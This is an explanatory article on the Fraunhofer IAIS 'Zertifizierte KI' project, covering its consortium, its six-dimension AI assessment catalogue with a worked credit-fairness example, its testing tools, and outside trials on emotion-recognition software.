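# Zertifizierte KI: the Fraunhofer IAIS project on testing and certifying AI

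## Origins, partners and course of the project

Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI") was a publicly funded project in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia that developed criteria, methods and software for testing AI systems. It ran from March 2021 to December 2026. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), an applied-research institute near Bonn, led a consortium of three universities and the German standards body DIN. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cyber security authority, was an associated partner. According to DIN's *Certified AI*, the project aimed to develop and standardise ways of testing, so that evaluations of different AI systems become comparable; despite the project's name, certificates would come later.

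### Assessment, certification and standards

An assessment is a structured examination of an AI application against stated criteria. The developer or an outsider can carry it out. An AI application includes the trained model, the data processing and the surrounding software, all in a given context of use. Pedestrian recognition in a car and in a building's surveillance system are therefore two applications, even if the model is the same.

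In certification, an independent body formally states that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?* (Baeva, Brunner and colleagues, 2023), which presents theses on voluntary certificates for AI products, starts from the everyday comparison with food, lifts and cars. A certificate's value depends on what the examiner looked at. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Maximilian Poretschkin distinguishes two approaches already used in IT security. A process test examines how an organisation develops and runs its AI, on the assumption that good processes lead to good applications. A product test examines one specific application, either by validating its functions or by showing through a risk analysis that the developer has dealt adequately with the significant risks.

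Conformity assessment is the legal counterpart, a procedure that shows whether a product meets legal requirements, in this case those of the EU AI Act. The Act requires it for high-risk systems, which are AI systems in categories subject to strict requirements. In some cases, a notified body, an organisation designated by a state for this purpose, must carry out the assessment.

All of these need criteria, which standards supply. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law it covers. Such criteria were largely missing for AI when the work began. An EU expert group and the German government's Data Ethics Commission had issued ethical guidelines, but Fraunhofer IAIS's *AI Assessment Catalog* describes them as often abstract,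 with hardly any concrete requirements for companies.

### Why learned software is hard to test

Engineers usually test software by testing each small unit and combining the results into a judgement about the whole. Poretschkin explains that a neural network cannot be divided into units like this because its behaviour comes from a large number of parameters fitted to data, so a tester can usually examine it only as a whole. Testers also cannot normally write a formula that specifies the inputs on which the network is reliable. Inconspicuous stickers on traffic signs completely confused one sign-recognition system.

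Testers usually rely on a statistical method instead, running the model on separate data that should have the same distribution as the training data and counting the errors. The result is only as good as the match between those data and the inputs the system receives in use. When the range of possible inputs is practically unlimited, as on a public road, it is very hard to tell how much of it a test has covered. Mathematical proofs about a network's possible outputs exist for certain architectures and restricted inputs, but for many applications Poretschkin did not consider them practical yet.

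A model can also score well for the wrong reason. One image classifier recognised horses by a watermark in the pictures, and testing it on pictures with the same watermark would not have exposed this.

A test result may also lose its validity over time, which is a problem for anyone who wants to base a certificate on it. Some systems keep learning in use, like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racist phrases from its users within a day. Even a model that has stopped learning can go wrong when its surroundings change and the incoming data no longer resemble the training data.

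### The white paper of 2019

Fraunhofer IAIS and the BSI announced the plan for a test catalogue before the project began, on 22 May 2019, at the German IT security congress in Bonn. The catalogue was meant to enable technical inspection organisations to judge AI applications competently. The two partners planned it within KI.NRW, North Rhine-Westphalia's platform for moving AI from research into companies, which the state government had launched at the end of 2018 and whose office Fraunhofer IAIS runs. The state's minister for economic affairs, Andreas Pinkwart, had both a commercial and a protective motive. In the announcement, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog zur Zertifizierung* (2019), he presents certification as a way to secure "AI made in Germany" as a mark of quality. The catalogue was due in early 2020.

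The white paper *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Cremers, Englander and colleagues, followed on 2 July 2019. Nine of its thirteen authors worked at Fraunhofer IAIS, three at the University of Bonn and one at the University of Cologne. They argued that people must trust AI for it to bring the growth that economists forecast, and that this trust requires applications that can be checked. In their view, users cannot check applications themselves because the data are too large and the models too complex, so accredited inspectors should assess whether an application is technically reliable and whether its use is lawful and ethically acceptable. A certificate would also let customers compare providers. They cited a McKinsey forecast for the growth but offered no evidence that certificates would raise trust or adoption.

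The core of the paper is a set of six audit areas, which the later catalogue kept as its six dimensions.

| Audit area | Guiding question | One of the paper's demands |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | Can people use the AI effectively and on their own terms? | Users can switch the application off completely |
| Fairness | Does it treat everyone concerned fairly? | Developers choose a definition of fairness and quantify it, for instance as comparable hit rates across groups |
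| Transparency | Can people understand its functions and decisions? | Experts can explain its general behaviour, though they need not predict every output |
| Reliability | Does it work dependably and robustly? | Developers turn requirements into measurements and target values |
| Security | Does it withstand attacks, accidents and errors? | The surrounding software steps in when the AI component cannot handle a fault itself |
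| Data protection | Does it protect private and other sensitive information? | Developers analyse whether someone could link anonymised data back to a person |

The areas were divided so that, as far as possible, a single specialist could evaluate each one. Attacks that the model itself fends off fall under reliability, while those that the surrounding software has to catch fall under security. Data protection covers personal data and also trade secrets, such as machine records that reveal how heavily a factory uses its equipment.

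The philosophers, led by Markus Gabriel at Bonn, began by narrowing the task. They set aside questions such as whether machines have rights or whether anyone should build a general intelligence, because these have no bearing on certifying a specific application. They also rejected the idea of programming a moral system into the machine that returns yes or no to every question, because ethics changes with historical experience and people do not agree on one correct system. Their remaining task was to write guidelines for how people use a given application, within the limits of human rights. A self-driving car is autonomous only in choosing its means, since people set its goals. The autonomy worth protecting is therefore the user's, and threats to it include excessive trust in the system and emotional ties to it.

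Frauke Rostalski, who holds a chair of criminal law at Cologne, led the legal work. The lawyers asked who bears responsibility when a learned model causes harm. They based their standard on the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution, under which the state may not degrade people to mere objects of its actions. Their test cases included predictive policing and forecasts of an offender's future risk. They also recognized that the law can require something engineers cannot deliver, such as unlimited transparency, and that the question is then whether the application is permissible at all.

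The paper handles conflicts between the areas through the principle of proportionality, which draws on both disciplines. An application that affects other people's rights must generally be transparent, but it may stay opaque in exceptional cases if weighing the interests on both sides justifies that. This is sensible law, but it makes it harder to issue comparable certificates, since two competent inspectors could weigh the same case differently. Cremers and colleagues accepted that nobody can settle such decisions in advance for all cases.

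### From announcement to flagship project

Cremers and colleagues had planned to publish a first catalogue at the beginning of 2020 and then start certifying, but by November 2020 no catalogue had appeared and the partners described their goal more modestly. On 24 November, BSI president Arne Schönbohm and Fraunhofer IAIS director Stefan Wrobel signed a cooperation agreement to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) names Zertifizierte KI as the first large undertaking under the agreement, with first assessments at companies to follow in 2021. The project started in March 2021 as one of KI.NRW's flagship projects, and the catalogue appeared in German that July.

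The division of labour followed the white paper, with economists and standards experts added:

- Fraunhofer IAIS coordinated the project and worked on test methods and tools.
- The University of Bonn contributed computer science and philosophy, through a chair of information systems and artificial intelligence and a chair of epistemology.
- The University of Cologne covered the law, through Rostalski's chair.
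- RWTH Aachen University brought in economics, through its chair for innovation, strategy and organisation. The project's studies included the economic potential of AI certification.
- DIN organised "user circles" with the other partners, in which companies and other interested parties discussed results and checked them against use cases. It also had the task of carrying suitable results into European and international standardisation.
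- The BSI contributed its experience with IT security standards.

About 25 further organisations joined as associated partners, from fields including telecommunications, finance, the chemical industry and trade. They were to say what they needed from a test, help set the criteria and run pilot assessments. North Rhine-Westphalia's ministry for economic affairs funded the project. DIN lists the funding code (005-2011-0053) but not the amount.

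Fraunhofer IAIS managed the state platform, led the flagship project under it and, in February 2025, opened a department, AI Assurance and Assessments, that sells AI assessments and testing software to companies. These roles do not discredit the research, but they give the institute a stake in the project's success, and most public accounts of the project come from the institute itself.

Wrobel directs the institute and is a professor of computer science at Bonn. Poretschkin, a physicist who had worked at the consultancy Bain & Company, was a project leader of the white paper. By 2022 he was leading the consortium, and according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz vertrauenswürdig und zuverlässig gestalten* (2025) he built up the new department that he now heads. Fabian Malms, also at the institute, led the project at its close.

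The institute does its more basic research outside this project. It led ML2R with TU Dortmund University and now takes part in ML2R's successor, the Lamarr Institute. KI.NRW's *NRW will in zwei Jahren zu den Top Ten Europas* (2019) describes ML2R as one of four national hubs for machine learning.

### The legal and ethical research

The philosophers Genovesi and Mönig objected to the project's list of audit areas. *Acknowledging Sustainability in the Framework of Ethical Certification for AI* (Genovesi and Mönig, 2022) argued that an ethical certificate should also cover sustainability. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, had already proposed sustainability as an additional criterion. In a talk on the project, *Certifying Sustainable AI in the framework of the AI.NRW flagship project*, Mönig and Genovesi said it should be a central criterion, because a certificate with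 "made in Germany" in its name should also reflect global responsibility. Fraunhofer IAIS did not adopt their proposal, and at the end of 2026 it still listed the same six dimensions as in 2019.

Other work dealt with particular uses of AI. The list of publications at the University of Bonn includes a 2023 volume on legal and ethical issues of recommender systems, and an article from the same year by Genovesi, Mönig and colleagues on standardising fairness evaluation in credit checks for small personal loans. Poretschkin uses credit as the example of an application whose fairness an assessor must examine thoroughly, unlike software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance.

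The philosophical part of the project ended with a conference in September 2025. The team's volume *Standardization of AI Ethics* (2026) still leaves open whether ethics can be standardised at all, and also raises the question of who audits the auditors. This fits the 2019 view that ethics is never fixed for good.

### Extension and close

The project was due to end in February 2026 but was extended to December. On 7 December the partners presented their results and a new edition of the catalogue at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. In Fraunhofer IAIS's report on the event, *KI-Qualität made in NRW* (2026), Malms speaks of a foundation for future test laboratories. Poretschkin points out that AI systems now plan and act on their own, which creates new difficulties for testers. The white paper had barely touched on this problem.

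## How the assessment catalogue works

In January 2023, Fraunhofer IAIS published an English edition of the catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). It is a translation of the 2021 German text, so it cites the European Commission's draft of the AI Act instead of the final law, and its content predates ChatGPT.

The catalogue runs to about 160 pages and covers applications based on machine learning. Developers can use it while they build an application and write its technical documentation. Assessors can use it to check that documentation or to plan their own tests, which provide more assurance than the developer's tests alone. The catalogue supplements existing tests of IT systems, so it leaves out matters such as code quality and hardware security.

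### The object of assessment

An AI application consists of an AI component and the embedding around it. The AI component includes the machine-learning model, which is the mathematical object that training produces, and the steps that prepare the model's inputs and process its outputs. The embedding is mostly conventional software. It stores data, calls the AI component, acts on its results, catches its failures and provides the interface to users or other systems.

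In a bank, for instance, the model might estimate how likely a customer is to default. The AI component would also turn the loan form into numbers, and the embedding would apply a cut-off and send borderline cases to a clerk. The application would be the lending decision. An assessor who looked only at the model would miss a cut-off that treats some customers unfairly.

Assessors also have to distinguish the application from any larger system that contains it. In a self-driving car, software that checks the pedestrian detector's results for consistency belongs to the application, while software that plans the route does not.

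### Six dimensions and 19 risk areas

Poretschkin and colleagues kept the six headings of the 2019 white paper and divided each into risk areas. Each risk area groups risks that similar measures can reduce.

| Dimension | Risk areas | Examples of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Fairness; control of dynamics | A recruitment tool favours men; retraining on users' labels introduces a new bias |
| Autonomy and control | Division of tasks between people and AI; information and empowerment | A lane-keeping system ignores orange markings and stops a driver from following a diversion |
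| Transparency | Transparency for users and affected people; transparency for experts; auditability; control of dynamics | A doctor cannot see which tissue led to a diagnosis |
| Reliability | Standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation; control of dynamics | Image noise hides a pedestrian; a model gives no realistic estimate of its own uncertainty |
| Safety and security | Functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics | A driverless vehicle loses its view of the road and has no safe way to stop; an attacker falsifies data |
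| Data protection | Personal data; business-relevant information; control of dynamics | Typing patterns reveal who a user is; a competitor reconstructs a model by querying it systematically |

Three of the reliability areas deal with different kinds of input. The AI component should process ordinary inputs correctly (standard cases) and cope with disturbed ones, such as a noisy image (robustness). It cannot be expected to handle inputs outside its intended domain, so developers need a way to detect and stop them (intercepting errors).

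"Control of dynamics" appears in every dimension except autonomy and control. It covers the two ways a test result can become invalid over time: model drift, caused by continued learning, and concept drift, caused by changed surroundings. A new law against setting insurance premiums by gender would be a case of concept drift. An application can pass before it goes into operation, because assessors mainly judge whether the planned monitoring would be sufficient. If they assess a running system, they should also check that the operator does the monitoring.

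### From the protection requirement to criteria

The procedure begins with a short profile of the application, covering its task, inputs, outputs, structure and intended use. The assessor or developer then rates the protection requirement in each dimension as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could cause. This step comes from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's method for basic IT security.

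Automated lending has a high protection requirement for fairness because it controls access to an essential service. The requirement is also high for reliability, since wrong decisions can cause major financial damage, and for data protection if the system processes account information. An application that recognises bird calls has a low requirement for autonomy and control, so its assessor can skip that dimension.

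Every assessment must cover reliability. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if wrong outputs did no significant damage, a program that produced random outputs could replace the application, and there would be no point in assessing it. Even if the safety dimension rates low, the assessor must examine functional safety when the developer relies on it to handle errors that the model detects.

The developer then analyses the risks in each remaining dimension, area by area. For fairness, the developer identifies groups that the application could disadvantage, starting with those defined by characteristics that Germany's equal treatment law protects, such as ethnic origin, gender, age and disability. The developer must also explain which differences in treatment are justified. Age may be a legitimate factor in an insurance premium, for example, if it correlates with the expected cost.

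The analysis leads to objectives that describe an acceptable remaining risk. The developer then translates these into criteria, if possible metrics with target intervals. For fairness, separate criteria apply to the outputs and to bias in the training data. Where numbers are unsuitable, the developer can use qualitative criteria, such as whether a significant proportion of test users found an explanation clear.

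### From measures to a verdict

The second half of the procedure works upwards from the evidence. Developers document what they have done to meet the criteria, in four categories:

- Data: they check the training data for bias and may reweight examples.
- AI component: they may build fairness into the training objective or correct unfair results afterwards, and they test the component on data it has not seen.
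- Embedding: they check that later processing does not make a fair result unfair, and test the complete application.
- Operation: they monitor the outputs and set out how they will improve the application if it becomes unfair.

The catalogue does not require every measure it lists, and others can be added, but the chosen measures must together reduce the risks enough. The evidence for each measure is documentation, a test report, a process description or some combination of these. The assurance argument, called "safeguarding argumentation" in the English edition, is the documented reasoning that links this evidence to the criteria.

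The assessor judges each risk area and records any criteria the application does not meet. An unmet criterion does not automatically mean failure. A summary of the dimension then classifies the remaining risks together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable.

The last step is to weigh conflicts between dimensions. In lending, more information about applicants usually makes predictions more accurate, but using it conflicts with data minimisation and can bring in sensitive characteristics. A model that experts can interpret may predict less accurately. Adding ways for staff to intervene can also give attackers more ways to access the system.

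An application cannot receive a positive verdict if the remaining risk in any examined dimension is unacceptable, and it receives one if the remaining risks in all dimensions are negligible. In cases between these two, it can pass only if its developer plausibly shows that conflicts between objectives make the remaining risks hard to avoid, and justifies the priorities chosen. This is stricter than the label "acceptable" suggests, because the cost of removing a risk does not by itself justify leaving it in place.

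### A credit model with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented. A bank uses a model to decide on credit applications from 500 people in group A and 500 in group B, and the bank is assumed to know which applicants are creditworthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 288 of 320 (90%) | 234 of 260 (90%) |
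| Other applicants approved | 12 of 180 (6.7%) | 6 of 240 (2.5%) |

The protection requirement for fairness is high, so the bank needs a criterion. The catalogue's list of fairness definitions includes statistical parity, meaning equal approval rates, and equal hit rates, meaning that creditworthy applicants in both groups have the same chance of approval. The model fails by 12 percentage points if the bank chooses statistical parity, but passes with no gap if it chooses equal hit rates.

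The results differ because 64% of the applicants in group A are creditworthy, compared with 52% in group B. Even a model that made no mistakes would approve 320 people in A and 260 in B, so it would fail the test of equal approval rates.

Equalising the approval rates would therefore make the bank's decisions less accurate. If the bank raised approvals in B to 300, at least 40 loans would go to people who are not creditworthy. If it lowered approvals in A to 240, it would turn away at least 80 creditworthy applicants. Conflicts like this one between fairness and reliability have to be settled in the final step.

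The test for equal hit rates also has a weakness, because it depends on the label "creditworthy". If group B had defaulted more often in the past because banks charged it higher interest, the test would treat the effect of that discrimination as a fact about the applicants. Choosing between the two tests therefore requires judging why the groups differ, which the model's outputs do not show.

### Who chooses the metric and the threshold

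Poretschkin and colleagues set no universal thresholds because the catalogue should work for every kind of machine-learning application, and a minimum value that suits one would be too low or too restrictive for another. Whoever applies the catalogue selects the metric and the target and must justify both in detail. For fairness, they list 19 definitions, and a developer who uses a different one must explain why. They took the same approach as IT-Grundschutz and the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products.

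In the credit example, two banks could use the same model, choose different tests and reach opposite results, each with a reasonable justification. A customer who saw only the results would learn little from comparing them, although comparable evaluations were one of the project's aims.

A developer can also pick whichever test the model passes. Tobias Weitzel describes this in *Fairwashing* (2026), a guest article in IT Finanzmagazin about fairness testing under the AI Act. He sits on DIN's committee for AI standards and develops AI compliance tools at the Frankfurt company spotixx, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He counts more than 70 fairness metrics and cites a 2016 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that some of them cannot all be met at once when the groups' underlying rates differ. He also cites Meding and Hagendorff, who in 2024 named the practice of searching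 for a favourable metric "fairness hacking".

There are also different ways to combine results. Weitzel points out that with applicants from 50 countries, comparing every pair of countries produces 1,225 results, which someone has to condense into a single answer.

The result also depends on the target. In the credit example, the approval rates fail if the bank allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points, but pass if it only requires B's rate to be at least 80% of A's, since 48% is exactly 80% of 60%. The 80% threshold is familiar from US employment law.

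The catalogue offers some protection against this by requiring the developer to document what fairness means in the context, derive the metric from that definition, and explain how any conflicting definitions were handled. But a developer who has already calculated every metric can write these documents afterwards as if the definition had come first, and an assessor who sees only the paperwork may not notice. The protection therefore depends heavily on assessors who know the field and run their own tests.

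Fraunhofer's reason is convincing against a single threshold for all applications, but it does not rule out a common threshold for one type of use. Poretschkin and colleagues cite an example from Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI, which recommends a BLEU score of at least 35 for machine translations of social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. BLEU measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. A standards body or regulator could set similar thresholds for consumer credit without changing the rest of the procedure.

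### Comparison with the EU Expert Group and ALTAI

The six dimensions are adapted from the seven requirements that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in April 2019. Four of the seven have a close counterpart: human agency and oversight; transparency; privacy and data governance; and diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The requirement of technical robustness and safety was split into two dimensions: reliability, and safety and security. Some topics also moved, such as the quality of training data, which comes mainly under reliability.

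The catalogue covers accountability in several places rather than as a separate dimension. Auditability is a risk area under transparency, and complaint channels fall under autonomy and control. For the final assessment, Poretschkin and colleagues say that someone in the organisation must confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

Societal and environmental well-being is largely missing from the catalogue. It mentions that AI can make people's skills redundant and blur responsibility for decisions, but leaves these questions out as too general. An assessor can hardly measure one product's effect on the labour market, but could measure its electricity use, so that omission is harder to defend. A later overview, *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (2024), uses essentially the same six headings and adds a seventh for environmental and societal impact.

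In July 2020, the Expert Group turned its requirements into a questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), which organisations can use to assess their own systems. A questionnaire is quick and helps a team notice what it has forgotten, but a truthful answer can leave the main issue unresolved. The bank in the example could answer that it has a procedure against bias and a metric for measuring it, without disclosing that approval rates differ by 12 points.

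An assurance argument requires more from the bank, which would have to name the groups at risk, explain why equal hit rates are the right criterion, give the target and the test result, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider can then challenge a particular step, such as the choice of metric. This takes far more work and expertise than filling in a list, and a well-written argument can still depend on a bad choice.

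### Several models and foundation models

Poretschkin and colleagues designed the procedure for applications with a single AI component. An ensemble, in which several models produce one joint prediction, can count as one model. If an application combines several different components, an assessor can examine each separately, but the catalogue does not address how they interact.

Testing each model separately can miss serious faults. For example, a bank might use one model to read payslips and another to score applicants. If the first misreads foreign payslips more often, the combined system can put foreign applicants at a disadvantage even if the second passes its fairness test on correct inputs.

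Foundation models raised a further problem because developers can adapt them to many different tasks, which leaves no single purpose from which to derive the risks. The project addressed this in a white paper, *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, published in German in January 2024 and in English that April. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers can demonstrate trustworthiness only for a specific application, because no set of tests could cover an open-ended range of tasks and nobody can weigh accuracy against fairness or privacy without knowing the use. For example, recognising people in camera images carries little risk when it switches on a porch light, but a great deal when it helps to run a driverless train.

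They therefore kept the catalogue's method and adapted it in six steps:

1. Define the task and the permitted inputs. In one experiment, a language model had to track a coin through a written description, and texts with more than two flips counted as outside its domain.
2. Analyse the risks of this particular use, and choose metrics and targets.
3. Select a foundation model, using the provider's documentation and public benchmarks.
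4. Select data for adapting and testing the model. Even a small amount of biased adaptation data can make the final application discriminate.
5. Develop and test the application with its own test cases. A model that summarises general texts well may do badly on legal documents.
6. Monitor the application in operation and test it again when the underlying model changes.

The main addition is the choice of a ready-made model, whose training data the developer usually cannot inspect. Mock and colleagues also add new risks to each dimension. A chatbot's confident tone can encourage blind trust, and the reasons it gives for an answer may be invented. Software that extracts information from job applications might list a certificate the applicant never had. Manipulated inputs can bypass a model's protective filters, and some queries can reveal sensitive training data.

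The white paper departs from the catalogue on conflicts between dimensions. Mock and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the metrics, with weights that reflect the protection requirements and risks. A very good result for accuracy can then make up for a poor one for privacy, whereas in the catalogue an unacceptable risk in one dimension rules out a positive verdict. The sum is useful for comparing candidate models, but it would be weaker than the catalogue's rule as a final verdict.

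Mock and colleagues also consider plugins, which let a model retrieve information or carry out actions such as sending an email. The model generates a call, and the surrounding software recognises and executes it, then adds the result to the model's input. Applications built this way can act as autonomous agents. Because nobody can guarantee at launch how the external systems will behave later, the paper recommends tests while the application is running. It lists unexpected behaviour by agents as a risk, but gives no criteria specific to agents. It also leaves open how to assess an application in which one foundation model calls another, a kind of interaction that the catalogue had excluded.

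## Testing tools and trials on real systems

An assessor who sees only the paperwork may not notice, for instance, that the developer never tried the model on pictures taken in the rain. In Fraunhofer IAIS's *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a white paper of May 2023, the institute's researchers therefore describe three depths of assessment, or assurance levels:

- Level 1 is a check of the documentation, which an assessor can carry out with the catalogue.
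- At level 2, a qualified assessor also runs technical tests, usually with software made for a particular dimension.
- Level 3 adds a formal argument that the developer has dealt with every AI risk. In 2023 this was still a research topic for many kinds of model.

A deeper assessment provides more assurance but costs more, so the level should depend on how critical the application is. The project built its tools for level 2. They also automate part of the work. The researchers did not expect assessments to become affordable enough for the market without this automation.

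### The shared platform

A tool for testing medical software is of little use for a self-driving car, so assessors need many different tools. But if each assessor uses their own, the results are hard to compare, because two tools may calculate the same metric differently. Developers have a similar problem when they change a model, because they have to test both versions under identical conditions to know if it has improved.

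The project developed a software framework with fixed interfaces between models, data and tools. An assessor combines these components into a workflow, for instance by running version 3 of a model on a dataset and passing the predictions to a tool. The framework stores the workflow, the results and the versions of everything involved so that others can repeat the test later. Assessors can use a graphical interface, and developers can also call the framework's functions from their own code.

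The researchers planned to build on this framework with an online platform where companies could use the tools in a browser. Companies that wanted full control could run the platform on their own servers, and other providers could add tools. The Fraunhofer IAIS researchers also called for approval criteria for the tools, because test results would help decide whether high-risk systems could go on sale. These plans were still a concept in 2023. In December 2026, Fraunhofer IAIS reported that the partners had built the platform, along with tools that it still described as prototypes.

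### What the six tools do

| Tool | Input | What it computes | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBench | Several models and test data | Performance over repeated runs, with statistical tests | A model that seems better only by chance |
| Semantic testing | Test data labelled with properties people understand | Performance for each value of a property | Poor results for one property, such as a certain car colour |
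| ScrutinAI | Predictions and descriptive data about each case | Charts and statistics for subsets that an analyst selects | Errors that cluster in one kind of case |
| RuleCreator | A table of cases with the errors marked | If-then rules for when errors occur | Combinations of features that go with failure |
| Fuzz testing | A starting set of test inputs | Random variations that cause errors or activate new parts of the model | Failures that the original test data did not expose |
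| Uncertainty evaluation | The model and its inputs | An estimate of uncertainty for each output | Outputs that nobody should rely on unchecked |

AIBench helps developers choose between models. If one model scores 91% and another 90% in a single run, that is weak evidence that the first is better, because retraining the same model from a different random start can also change its score by a percentage point. The tool therefore combines several runs and tests whether the difference is statistically significant.

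Even a reliable average can hide a serious fault. In an invented example, a model finds 950 of 1,000 cars, or 95%, but only 20 of the 50 orange ones. Its rate is therefore 40% for orange cars and 98% for all others. Semantic testing exposes this by calculating the rate for each colour, which is only possible if someone has recorded the colours. Real datasets often lack such information, so testers frequently use computer-generated images, where every property is known. However, a model may behave differently on real photographs.

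ScrutinAI leaves more of the search to a person. The white paper illustrates it with a network that analyses CT scans. An analyst looks through the charts and images, forms a hypothesis about where the model fails, selects the matching cases and checks whether the errors cluster there. The findings can lead to a new hypothesis or go back to the developers.

RuleCreator automates a similar search in tables. The user specifies an error, for instance that a speech system fails to understand a sentence, and the tool looks for conditions under which it occurs, such as "the speaker is male and has a Frisian accent". The user also sets how many errors a rule must cover and how many false alarms it may produce. In a search through thousands of combinations, some rules will fit by coincidence, so an assessor should check the rules on new data.

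Fuzz testing creates cases that the test data do not contain. The tool picks an input, changes it at random and gives it to the model. It keeps the new input if the prediction is wrong or poor, or if the input strongly activates neurons that earlier tests barely activated. This continues until the computing budget runs out or a critical error occurs. The changes have to suit the application. For example, adding a little rain to a picture of a pedestrian does not change the correct answer, but cropping the picture might remove the pedestrian.

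The researchers suggest that neuron coverage, the share of neurons a test activates, can indicate when the test is sufficiently complete. That seems optimistic, because a modest number of varied inputs could activate every neuron at least once and still miss the combinations that cause failures.

Uncertainty evaluation deals with errors that the developer cannot remove. In one of the white paper's examples, a driving system reports four objects, two of which do not exist. Both false reports have high uncertainty, so the software can filter them out. In other applications, it could pass uncertain cases to a person. Both approaches miss errors made with high confidence, so they depend on good calibration, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

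The six tools mainly test reliability, with some use for fairness and transparency. None measures whether a model leaks personal data or whether users can effectively override it.

### The paper's example of combining tools

The Fraunhofer IAIS researchers also describe how three of the tools could make an opaque model easier to understand:

1. Fuzz testing uses the training and test data to produce a set of interesting inputs for the model.
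2. An analyst examines the relevant properties in ScrutinAI and looks for visible patterns.
3. RuleCreator searches the input data for logical patterns and expresses them as rules.
4. The developer uses these rules to train a second, simpler model that people can interpret.
5. The analyst compares the two models' results.

If the results match, the simple model is a readable approximation of the opaque one. The example is schematic and includes no dataset or measured result. Any such substitute can also agree with the original model on 95% of cases but differ on the rare ones that matter, or reach the same answers for different reasons. An assessor would have to examine the disagreements closely before using the simple model as evidence.

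### Trials with companies

Fraunhofer says that trials in industry went well but has published little about them. According to Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI*, many pilot projects tested the catalogue "with successful results". The page names no company or system and does not explain what counted as success. When the project ended, Malms said the partners had demonstrated trustworthiness on real systems in real companies, and Fraunhofer IAIS mentioned trials of the platform and tools in various industries, again in general terms.

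At the Hannover Messe industrial fair in April 2024, the institute exhibited a testing tool for AI in manufacturing. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Lösungen für leistungsfähige und vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) explains the method, which describes the possible inputs with a set of meaningful parameters and then searches that space for errors. Poretschkin said many companies had asked for help because they wanted to move AI prototypes into series production. His account is evidence of demand but does not cover the tool's results in any factory.

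The best-documented company case is BITMARCK, an IT provider whose customers include more than 80% of Germany's statutory health insurers. Sermad Abbas, a data scientist at the company, describes it in a chapter of *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the project. BITMARCK built the catalogue's six dimensions into its development process, which divides each AI project into phases. Teams keep a profile of the system, diagrams of its architecture, a record of how it uses data, and "decision records" on the questions that matter in each phase. They must meet a checklist of minimum requirements before moving to the next phase.

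BITMARCK began with one team in the earliest phase. Lisa Prepens, a data scientist at the company, recalls that the decision records were an enormous amount of work at first, and that it was not always clear how the questions related to the project. The next phase was easier, partly because the team could build on its earlier answers. BITMARCK also replaced the open questions about data with tick boxes and tables so that teams could answer faster.

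This account is useful because it includes the difficulties, although BITMARCK's staff had good reason to present their employer favourably. It describes how the company develops software and does not report test results for any particular system. Fraunhofer has not named any system certified as a result of the project.

### Two studies of emotion recognition

Researchers outside the consortium carried out the most detailed trials of the catalogue. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied it to software that recognises emotions in faces. They worked at Graz University of Technology and Know Center Research, a research company in the same city.

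They chose RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face, and the plot changes depending on whether the open-source program EmoPy detects anger, fear, calm or surprise. EmoPy's code was public and fairly well documented, but they still had to assume which version of the model the installation used.

They rated the protection requirement as medium for fairness, reliability, autonomy and control, and data protection, and as low for the other two dimensions. To limit the work, they examined only reliability and fairness in detail. Neither assessment was positive. For reliability, the model performed well enough for its purpose, but complete documentation and robustness tests were missing. For fairness, nobody had defined which groups to compare or which metric to use. The lead developer answered questions, but the developers had stopped working on the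 model years before, so no one could correct the faults.

The second study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), continues the first. The researchers rebuilt the model so that they could change it, then improved it and assessed the same two dimensions again.

| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
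| Images before artificial variations | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% (validation data) | 68.19% (test data from a new dataset) |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. With four emotions, a model that rated them all equally likely would have the maximum entropy, about 1.39, and a confidence of 25%. The rebuilt model therefore gave the four emotions nearly equal probabilities, even when its top choice was correct. Autischer and colleagues conclude that technical testing can find faults that a documented accuracy figure does not show.

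That conclusion is plausible, but this example does not fully prove it. The 2025 paper lists 15,640 trainable parameters for the original model, about nine times as many as the rebuilt one had. The low confidence may therefore have come from the reconstruction rather than from EmoPy.

The improvement is also harder to measure than it appears from the table, because the two accuracy figures come from different data. Higher confidence is not always better either. If 78.7% is the average over all predictions, the improved model's confidence was about ten percentage points higher than its accuracy. The model would then have gone from underconfident to overconfident, a calibration problem that Fraunhofer's uncertainty tool addresses.

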